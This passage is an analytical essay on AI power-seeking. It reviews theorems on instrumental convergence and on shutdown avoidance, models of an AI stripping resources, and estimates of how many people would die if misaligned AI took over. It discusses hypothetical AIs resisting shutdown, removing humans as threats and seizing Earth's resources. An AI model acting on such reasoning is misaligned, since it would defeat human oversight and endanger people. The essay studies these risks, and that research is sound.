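A small error everywhere is much safer than a large error in a few places. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but fairly robust once they are written out in full as a utility function. Let *U* be the full human utility function, and suppose that an optimizer maximizes *U* + *W*, where *W* never varies by more than one unit. If *x* is the state it chooses and *y* is the best state for humans, then *U*(*x*) + *W*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*) + *W*(*y*), so

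$$U(y) - U(x) \le W(x) - W(y) \le 1$$

The optimizer can lose at most one unit of human value, however powerful it is. In the railway example, an agent whose values were always within 0.1 of the human ones could never prefer the crash. Such a guarantee is difficult to get for states that nobody has checked.

Some training methods systematically produce a bad proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes an agent that learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but eat them for their health. A common learning method assumes that people choose for immediate reward, so it can mistake a means for an end.

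Their example has three states: an ordinary one with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, then returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again. People choose the stepping stone because it leads to the goal, so if the method learns from comparisons between single steps, it gives the stepping stone a high reward. The agent then stays there forever, with an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible. This happens even with unlimited data, because every new comparison contains the same mistake.

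## Do most ways of reaching a hard target pass through gaining power?

In that example, people put up with the stepping stone because it leads to one goal, but other steps help with many goals. Money is as useful to someone who wants to sail around the world as to someone who wants to found a hospital, so we might expect an agent to seek it even if we don't know what the agent wants.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would try to stay in operation, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence covers much the same aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these aims as forms of power, because each increases what an agent can bring about.

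An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it also matters how much power an agent seeks. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world, partly because they also care about other people. A prediction of catastrophe is justified only if agents with most goals would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

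### A theorem about open options

The best-known formal result uses a standard model of step-by-step choice called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

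Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, kept the states and actions fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policies had in common. Consider a small tree in which one action leads to an end state, *a*, and another leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to *b*, *c* or *d*. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and is so patient that only that state's reward matters.

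If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Heading for the junction is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. With *n* end states beyond the junction, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

The theorem doesn't need this distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on *a* in 6 of them and beyond the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of these rearrangements an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favor one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favor the first as favor the second.

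The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes *a* the best end state, swapping the rewards of *a* and *b* makes *b* the best, and *b* lies beyond the junction. No two reward functions become the same one after the swap, so for every member of the orbit that favors *a*, there is a different member that favors the junction. The extra end states *c* and *d* can only add to the number of members that favor the junction.

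In general, the swap works if one action leads to a relabeled copy of everything the other leads to, and possibly to other states as well. The agent must also have no other route to those states. If it could go back from *a* and try the junction, its first step wouldn't commit it to either option.

Turner and colleagues also define a quantity they call POWER, the average of how well an agent could do from a given state across many possible reward functions:

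$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\*_R(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state *s* under reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for being in *s* at the start, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so POWER is 1/2 at *a* and 3/4 at the junction.

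POWER is easy to confuse with optimization power. POWER is high when the agent can reach many outcomes, whereas optimization power is high when the outcome it does reach was unlikely without it. In the tree, the agent first goes to the junction, which keeps three end states open, so that it can then pick its favorite and close off the other two. If all four end states were equally likely at the start, reaching the favorite takes 2 bits of optimization power.

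Being switched off resembles *a*, because it leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given state like this, most reward functions favor ending up somewhere else, provided the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, going left means being eaten by a ghost, which leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of ways to carry on. Most reward functions therefore favor not going left, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

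The same reasoning suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it rules out every future in which the vase is intact. Keeping options open can protect variables that the target doesn't constrain, at least until the agent commits to one outcome.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources, leaving less for everyone else. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

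### Agents that don't optimize

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory to what they call retargetable decision-makers. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that a wide range of such decision-makers tend to seek power across their possible parameter settings, and that useful AI training processes are often retargetable.

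The tree shows why optimality isn't essential. Suppose an agent picks at random among the end states whose reward is above some threshold. If the rewards are still independent draws from one distribution, and at least one passes the threshold, the agent chooses *a* one time in four and goes through the junction the other three times. The same is true of an agent that seeks the lowest reward. All that matters about the agent is that its choice depends on the rewards and treats the four end states alike. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that goes to *a* whatever its reward function, because that machine isn't retargetable.

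The extension also gives a lower bound on how strong the tendency is. As the power at stake grows, a greater share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking. In the tree, for example, the share rises from 75% to 99% if there are 99 end states beyond the junction instead of three.

These theorems are about most goals, whereas Bensinger's argument is about most plans for a single goal. Every successful plan goes through the junction if the target is *b*, and none does if it is *a*. The theorems can support his premise that gaining resources helps with almost any goal, but they don't establish what most plans for building brain emulation would involve, which depends on how that particular target connects to the rest of the world.

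### How to count the outcomes

The three-in-four result depends on counting shutdown as one outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave. If *a* in the tree became nine end states that differed only in how many sheep the agent had counted, nine of the twelve end states would be in Dreamland. Most reward functions would then favor Dreamland, for the same reason that most previously favored staying switched on.

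Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the result still holds, there is an easy way to make most agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would regard the dream states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. A defender could reply that real goals are usually about the outside world, which an agent in Dreamland can no longer influence. The reply is sensible, but it assumes something about the content of the goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption.

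He also objects that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Listing further crimes he might have committed would increase the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making him any more dangerous. (Orbits give every rearrangement equal weight, and Turner and colleagues themselves say that some may be likelier than others in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions.)

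Thorstad also objects that, in the case for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance mainly helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, and leaves open why the agent would try. An agent may gain POWER because it wants to save the whales. He seems right about the theorem, but an agent could come into conflict with people by resisting shutdown even if disempowering them wasn't its goal, so the distinction is less sharp than he makes it.

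### What random desires would favor

Gallow tests instrumental convergence on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This counts less against the thesis than it may seem to, because resources are useful for later choices, and no later choices follow a one-off decision.

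With later choices included, he finds a bias toward keeping them available. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, all equally likely to be her favorite, she will let the first go by nine times in ten. She also tends to preserve her desires. If she can keep them and choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that leads to a third, the odds favor keeping them by two to one when her desires for the three are independent draws from one distribution. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals.)

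An option can leave more choices for later and still risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at once, because only one plan has her stop immediately and many have her play at least one round. As with Dreamland, this depends on treating similar outcomes as separate. "Safe after three rounds" counts as a different outcome from "safe now", and she may happen to want it more.

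Gallow finds another bias, toward actions that leave less to chance. The value to Sia of an action with uncertain results is an average over many outcomes, and averages tend to be middling, so an action with a sure result is more often her best option, and also her worst. Gaining power may leave a lot to chance, because other people could respond in many ways. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said that one bias favors power-seeking plans because they are more numerous, while the other disfavors them because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

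He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but at best weakly supports the idea that catastrophe is the default. A bias can make an outcome more likely and still leave it very unlikely. For example, a person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Delays and other drawbacks can also outweigh the biases. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would delay the delivery.

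### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney looks for the part of the thesis that holds up despite such doubts. He uses finite decision trees, and the agent's goals need not be rewards added up over time. He represents what an agent can achieve from a position as a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome. His random agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions a nonzero probability, and give zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. He requires his results to hold for every such distribution.

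He compares positions in four ways:

| One position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries ... | How a random agent chooses between them |
|---|---|
| includes all of the other's and more | It is more likely to choose the more powerful one |
| includes all of the other's, and none of those lies on its boundary | It almost surely chooses the more powerful one |
| includes a relabeled copy of the other's and more | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one, and may be no more likely |
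| includes such a copy, none of which lies on its boundary | It is more likely to choose the more powerful one |

The first comparison covers survival, assuming a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead. It also covers free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The second describes an ideal all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power, that improves the agent's chances whatever it wants. An agent would accept at least a small risk to get such a resource.

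Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons often don't apply. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can fill the gap. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

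An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance of success is 11/12. An agent that finds only one outcome acceptable prefers the second position, where its chance of success is 25%, to the first, where it is about 11%. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what kind of goal the agent has.

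The predictions are strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected utility maximizers would want such power unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about AI agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it carries great risks. Opportunity therefore matters here too, as it did in the objections to Bensinger.

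Only the result in the second row of the table indicates how large the preference for power is. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but he doesn't claim that real AI agents will have anything close to random goals. Real agents might also dislike seeking power in itself, in which case they might not seek it however useful it was.

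An agent can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### When a harder target makes power more attractive

Bensinger's argument works only if the pull toward power grows as targets get harder. The lower bound on retargetable decision-makers doesn't address this, since it concerns how much power is at stake. Tarsney's example with ten outcomes is more relevant, because an agent that accepts only one outcome has a harder target than an agent that accepts nine. But the example shows only that the two agents want different kinds of power, not that either wants it more.

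To test the claim in a larger tree, suppose that one action leads to 10 end states and another to 990, all equally likely without the agent. A target is some number of acceptable end states, chosen at random.

| Acceptable end states | Bits needed | Only the larger branch works | Both work | Only the smaller branch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 35% | 65% | 0% |
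| 1 | 10.0 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

In this world, a harder target strengthens the effect. An agent with an easy target can almost always find an acceptable outcome on either branch, so it has no reason to prefer one. An agent with a single acceptable outcome nearly always has to take the larger branch. But the chance that the larger branch is necessary can't exceed that branch's share of the end states. If there are a million end states and 1% of them are on the smaller branch, hitting a single one takes about 20 bits, and the larger branch is still necessary only 99% of the time.

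The tree also assumes that more options cost nothing. Suppose instead that an agent has a probability *q*₀ of reaching its target directly, and *q*₁ if it gains power first. The attempt to gain power fails with probability *p*, and the agent then has no chance of reaching the target. If nothing else matters to it, the attempt is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*q*₁ > *q*₀, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{q_0}{q_1}$$

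If power would raise the chance of success from 90% to 99%, the agent should accept a risk of up to about 9%. If power would raise it from 0.1% to 50%, the agent should accept a risk of up to 99.8%. The agent should accept more risk in the second case because the target is harder to reach directly.

This effect depends on the ratio *q*₁/*q*₀, not on difficulty alone. If power only raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.11%, the acceptable risk would again be about 9%. Filling a hard drive takes 8 trillion bits of optimization, but the direct method almost always works, so gaining power first hardly helps. The ratio plays the same role as the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation of how many successful plans include seizing resources.

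The same formula limits how much power an agent should seek. Once its chance of success is 99%, it should accept a risk of only about 0.9% to gain the power that would raise that chance to 99.9%. It would still take the extra power if doing so had no risk or other downside, but it might stop much earlier if it also cared about the people it would have to push aside, as Thorstad's comparison with bank robbery suggests.

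Greater ability can therefore have opposing effects. It can lower *p* by making an attempt to seize power less likely to fail. It can also raise *q*₀, so that a target that once seemed to require control of half the world's laboratories needs only one.

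## Do strong optimizers disturb only what competes for the resources they need?

An optimizer that needs only one laboratory seems to have no reason to interfere with anyone outside it. The hopeful view is that the same holds for optimizers of any strength, because they have no motive to touch what they neither need nor fear. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

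The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Gallow quotes the line in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*. Nate Soares of MIRI said something similar on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he described very smart machines rearranging the world for their own purposes while "we die as a side effect".

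Such a side effect could come about in at least four ways. An optimizer might use something as material or energy, or remove it as a threat. It might damage the thing with by-products, as a factory does when it warms a river. Or its actions might be too coarse to spare bystanders, as when a net meant for tuna also catches dolphins. Only the first of these is competition for resources. The hopeful view already allows for the removal of threats, but by-products and coarse actions can harm things that the optimizer doesn't need and that don't threaten it.

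### An agent that doesn't care about one region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares study competition for resources with a model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources from a pool and takes one action in every region. A region's next state depends on its current state and the action taken there, which also determine what resources the agent gets back. The agent's utility is a sum of separate utilities for the regions' final states:

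$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent chooses a strategy that maximizes this sum. It is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same for every possible state of the region.

An indifferent agent may still want what the region contains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that gives back everything it borrows and produces something new. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. (Strictly, the definition excludes panels, since every single step has to return what it used.)

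They prove in their first theorem that if the agent is indifferent to a region and has enough idle resources for a cheap lunch there, at least one of its best strategies gathers resources from the region. But a strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good.

The second theorem gives conditions under which every optimal strategy takes something from the region. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without using anything from this one. The conditions are that a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, and that the plan leaves free whatever the cheap lunch has to borrow. A strategy that takes nothing is then not optimal, because it can achieve at most *u* elsewhere and the region itself contributes the same utility whatever happens to it.

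A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent could achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 103 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 2, the agent still takes some of the resources. If the region's state could change it by 5, the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent takes any.

"Takes something" is a weaker claim than it may sound, since a single resource-gathering action is enough to satisfy the theorems. Showing that the agent strips a region bare requires more assumptions, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply in an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the cell and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares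 about.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region of ten bits, and the other regions contain at least ten 0s. Every optimal strategy then burns at least nine of the ten bits. If two were left, the agent could use their energy to flip a 0 elsewhere, or to avoid burning a bit in a region it cares about. But if the other regions contained only three 0s, three units of energy would flip them all, and the agent would have no reason to burn the remaining seven bits.

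Caring about the region doesn't necessarily protect it either. An agent that wants 1s there will burn each bit or set it to 1, with at most one exception. If the inhabitants wanted the pattern 0110100110, they would lose it whether the agent wanted 1s or was indifferent.

In the model, the agent therefore has no reason to strip a region if extraction uses more resources than it yields, if the yield wouldn't help it do better elsewhere, or if it values the region's present state more than the gain. MIRI's announcement of the paper (2015) summarizes the main condition for stripping a region, which is that the extracted resources are more useful than those used to extract them. Abundant resources elsewhere aren't enough to protect a region, since an agent that can mine the asteroids more easily than Earth may still gain by mining both.

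Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider it implausible that Earth would take too many resources to exploit. A square meter of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores around 10⁸ joules. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the same ten-to-one ratio from memory. These figures also suggest that an agent that already controls the Sun would gain little from this stored energy. Even if every square meter of the planet, sea included, held 10⁸ joules, the total would be about 5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in less than 0.2 milliseconds.

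The model leaves out most of the other ways to cause harm. One region can affect another only through the agent's resources, so actions have no by-products in other regions. The agent can choose a separate action for each region, so it never has to use one that affects several at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can represent the agent's own destruction only crudely, which makes the model a poor guide to threats. They also assume a perfect maximizer that is more or less omniscient, and acknowledge that the results may have little bearing on what a limited system would manage to do.

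### Heat that nobody wanted

Almost all the energy that machines use becomes heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith call the resulting ceiling on growth the Kelvin Limit (discussed in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount. Its effective temperature, the temperature of an ideal radiator that gives off that much heat, is about 255 K. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If machines release additional heat *Q*, and *S* is the sunlight Earth absorbs, the new effective temperature is

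$$T = 255 \left(1 + \frac{Q}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an article on an industry forum. Multiplying that figure gives these results:

| Heat released (watts) | Multiple of present human power use | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.01 K |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 | 0.6 K |
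| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 600 | 6 K |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 | 48 K |

At 6,000 times present energy use, machines would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, and Earth's effective temperature would reach about 303 K. The surface is warmer than the effective temperature because the atmosphere traps heat. If the average surface temperature rose in proportion to the effective temperature, it would go from 15°C to about 69°C. This heat would evaporate seawater even if the optimizer had no use for the oceans, and the added vapor would trap more heat, so the real outcome would probably be worse.

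The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. The table assumes a source such as fusion or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly divert sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. But to collect comparable power, they would have to cover much of the planet, and the optimizer would then compete with people for land and sunlight.

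How soon this could matter depends on how fast power use grows. At the tenfold growth per century in the Energy Central article, a 6,000-fold increase would take nearly 380 years. If power use doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that an economy able to reproduce itself with free labor would double about once a year.

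Binder has also looked for the physical limits on such growth. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he points out that an economy running on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels repay the energy used to build them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that he designed a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks. According to Epoch AI, this is the only public example of its kind, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be for advanced AI to build the more exotic technologies in these debates, such as a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around the Sun).

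An optimizer would have reason to limit the heat, since its machines need cooling, and it might move them into space for that reason. But it would protect the climate only as far as its machines required, and many machines run well at temperatures that would kill a person.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under Soares's post that the by-products of rapid industrialization could wreck the climate, and that this danger is more plausible and much more important than a Dyson sphere. People already damage habitats this way without wanting anything from the animals there.

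### Threats and coarse actions

Soares also expects an indifferent AI to remove people as a threat, because they might build a rival AI. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to ensure they never succeed.

Christiano replied that this matters mainly for weak AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, added that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

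But a weak AI would still need people to run its power stations, so killing everyone would probably doom it, as AI Impacts, a research group, points out. The motive to remove people as a threat should therefore be strongest during the period when an AI can keep its machines running without people but still has reason to fear them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether an AI could take control during it without mass killing.

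In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that people would fight back if industry were destroying their surroundings, so they are unlikely to die passively from industrial growth unless they had lost all their power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, industrial by-products could provoke people who had previously posed no threat into becoming a threat.

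Coarse actions are harder to analyze because they depend on the tools available. Builders of a solar farm who want to spare the desert's tortoises have to find them and work around them. A more capable optimizer could do this with less effort, just as a machine that recognizes weeds can spare plants that spraying the whole field would kill. Greater ability could therefore reduce this kind of damage, but only if the optimizer has some reason to use its precision that way.

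### Leaving a hole for Earth

At the scale of a star, sparing Earth would be extraordinarily cheap. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, while Earth blocks a disk of its own radius *r*. The share it intercepts is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4 \times 10^6}{2 \times 1.5 \times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

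Yudkowsky accepts the figure but denies that it means an AI would spare Earth. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will pay. An AI that leaves a hole in its Dyson sphere gets slightly less energy for its goals, so it would need a reason to leave one for Earth.

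He adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Yudkowsky argues that humanity can't count on trade to keep its sunlight, as some people expect. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other side's land. Suppose that the people on a plot of land can sell an AI goods worth 1 unit a day, while the AI could use the same sunlight to make 100. Compared with ignoring them, the AI gains 1 unit a day by trading and 100 by seizing the plot, minus the resources it uses to seize it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent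 likewise trades only as long as it gains more that way than by force.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* objected that he hadn't shown that disassembling people would take fewer resources than trading with them, since they might resist. Others replied that Yudkowsky expects technology that would make resistance impossible, in which case disassembling people would take almost no resources.

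The argument also depends on the AI wanting all of the Sun's energy. An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to build the sphere. Yudkowsky's practical answer is that a company would consider such an AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. His technical answer is that training might produce a utility function with a hundred strange pieces, and the AI would keep wanting more energy if even one piece could always do slightly better with it, just as if there were always another 0 to flip in the Bit Universe.

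### How much caring would be enough

Several commenters argue that the Arnault analogy proves less than Yudkowsky wants. Arnault would go broke if he gave $77 to everyone on Earth, but an AI would be sparing only one Earth. He has also given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06% of the fortune in the example, which is more than a million times the share of sunlight that Earth needs. One commenter proposed a different analogy, in which a founder's company made $77 a year until Arnault seized it and built it into an empire. If the founder asked to keep the $77 to avoid starving, Arnault might well agree.

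Another commenter countered that such analogies give humans a special status that an AI might not recognize, since it could support endless other things with the same resources. The reply was that people already exist, so an AI that transforms the solar system can't avoid deciding what happens to them. This seems right, but it doesn't determine how the AI will decide.

Christiano thinks the crux is how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans. He estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources by killing them, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honoring gods they doubt exist. He sees no basis for confidence that an AI would care less than that about the civilization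 that created it.

Soares replied that his post concerned only an AI that was utterly indifferent. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but suspects that such an AI would build an improved substitute for us. He thinks that getting an AI to care about us in the right way, even a tiny bit, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to his and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

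An AI might also spare people out of caution. Shulman mentions uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond. If the AI expected to meet alien civilizations, for example, it might not want a reputation for destroying the weak, or might hope that they would pay for the survivors. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their AI in some other world could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that took this seriously might spare humanity in case it was being tested. These arguments are highly speculative, but sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources that even a small expected benefit could justify it.

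Keeping people alive may not look like a small sacrifice to every AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. An AI that takes a long view would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain. But an AI that values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait would lose about 0.9% from a month's delay. Greenblatt adds that several AIs in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down. Even a patient AI might never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organizations.

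Keeping people alive could also become more expensive as the environment disappears. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for someone's survival. That is enough while air and food are readily available, but if the AI's economy is dismantling Earth, the person needs an artificial habitat, which costs more than $1.

### Losing the oceans without losing everyone

An AI that cared slightly about people might save them without saving the planet. As Greenblatt points out, it could boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep humans alive in a shelter. He estimates that preserving Earth would take more resources than that, though still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Storing people only as computer emulations might take a trillionth. An AI could therefore overwrite almost everything on Earth without causing human extinction. Conversely, a plague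 that killed every human could leave most other species and the climate much as they were.

Greenblatt's rough guess is that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He puts the chance that the AI would care at least slightly about people at around 85%, and the chance that this concern would fail to protect them at around 20%. Together these give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern would exist and be sufficient. The rest of his estimate allows for stronger concern, killing during the takeover itself, and AIs that actively want people dead. A reader who accepted most of the framework put the chance of slight concern at only 10–15%. There is no data to settle the matter, and the gap between the two guesses fairly indicates how uncertain it is.

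A data center that draws one gigawatt raises Earth's effective temperature by about half a millionth of a degree, however many bits of optimization its work represents. At that scale, the hopeful view is close to right about waste heat, although a data center might still do great harm in other ways, such as by designing a plague.

An optimizer confined to Earth but able to use 6,000 times as much power as humanity does now would make the planet uninhabitable by default. To keep the rise in effective temperature to one degree, it would have to limit the heat it releases to about 95 times present human power use, which means giving up more than 98% of the power available to it from sources that add heat.

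Once the optimizer could collect all the Sun's light, it would give up less than a billionth of that light by leaving Earth its share. The fraction of its potential resources that it would give up to spare Earth is therefore highest in the middle, when its industry has outgrown the planet but hasn't yet moved off it. The delays that Christiano and Greenblatt estimate come from going through that stage more slowly. A patient optimizer with slight concern for people would probably accept a delay of a month, but one racing a rival might not, even if it cared just as much.

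## Is the number of bits a fact about the optimizer or about our description?

To calculate optimization power, an observer must first choose a baseline distribution, a way of dividing up the outcomes and a preference ordering. Waste heat, by contrast, is the same number of watts whoever measures it. If the number of bits varies widely with the observer's choices, calling a state "hard to attain" may reflect those choices more than the state itself.

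### The world without the optimizer

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a measure of optimization like Claude Shannon's bits for information. A commenter on the post noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we only count states, the two tacos score the same, so we need probabilities. Suppose an hour of wandering would turn up a taco one time in four in the city and one time in a million in the desert. Getting a taco then takes 2 bits in the city and about 20 in the desert, which seems right. But we had to know how hard tacos are to find before we could calculate either number. The commenter concluded that working out the default distribution is the entire problem.

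Reasonable baselines can give very different numbers of bits. Suppose someone drives a friend to the airport, passing 20 junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one sequence of turns gets them there by five. If the car would otherwise have turned at random, arriving on time takes about 32 bits. If the friend would otherwise have called a taxi, with a 90% chance of arriving on time, it takes about 0.15 bits. The first baseline measures how much it helps to know the way, while the second measures how much the friend needed the favor.

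The passenger believes that his friend will reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that to get the random-turn baseline, the passenger has to forget that anyone is steering while keeping the streets, the car and the traffic as they were. This is easy with one driver, but it would be much harder with an AI that had written most of a company's software for years. A general procedure would have to separate the agent from its surroundings in order to remove it, so it would need some way of detecting agents. Demski therefore thinks the measure can only check something already suspected of being an agent.

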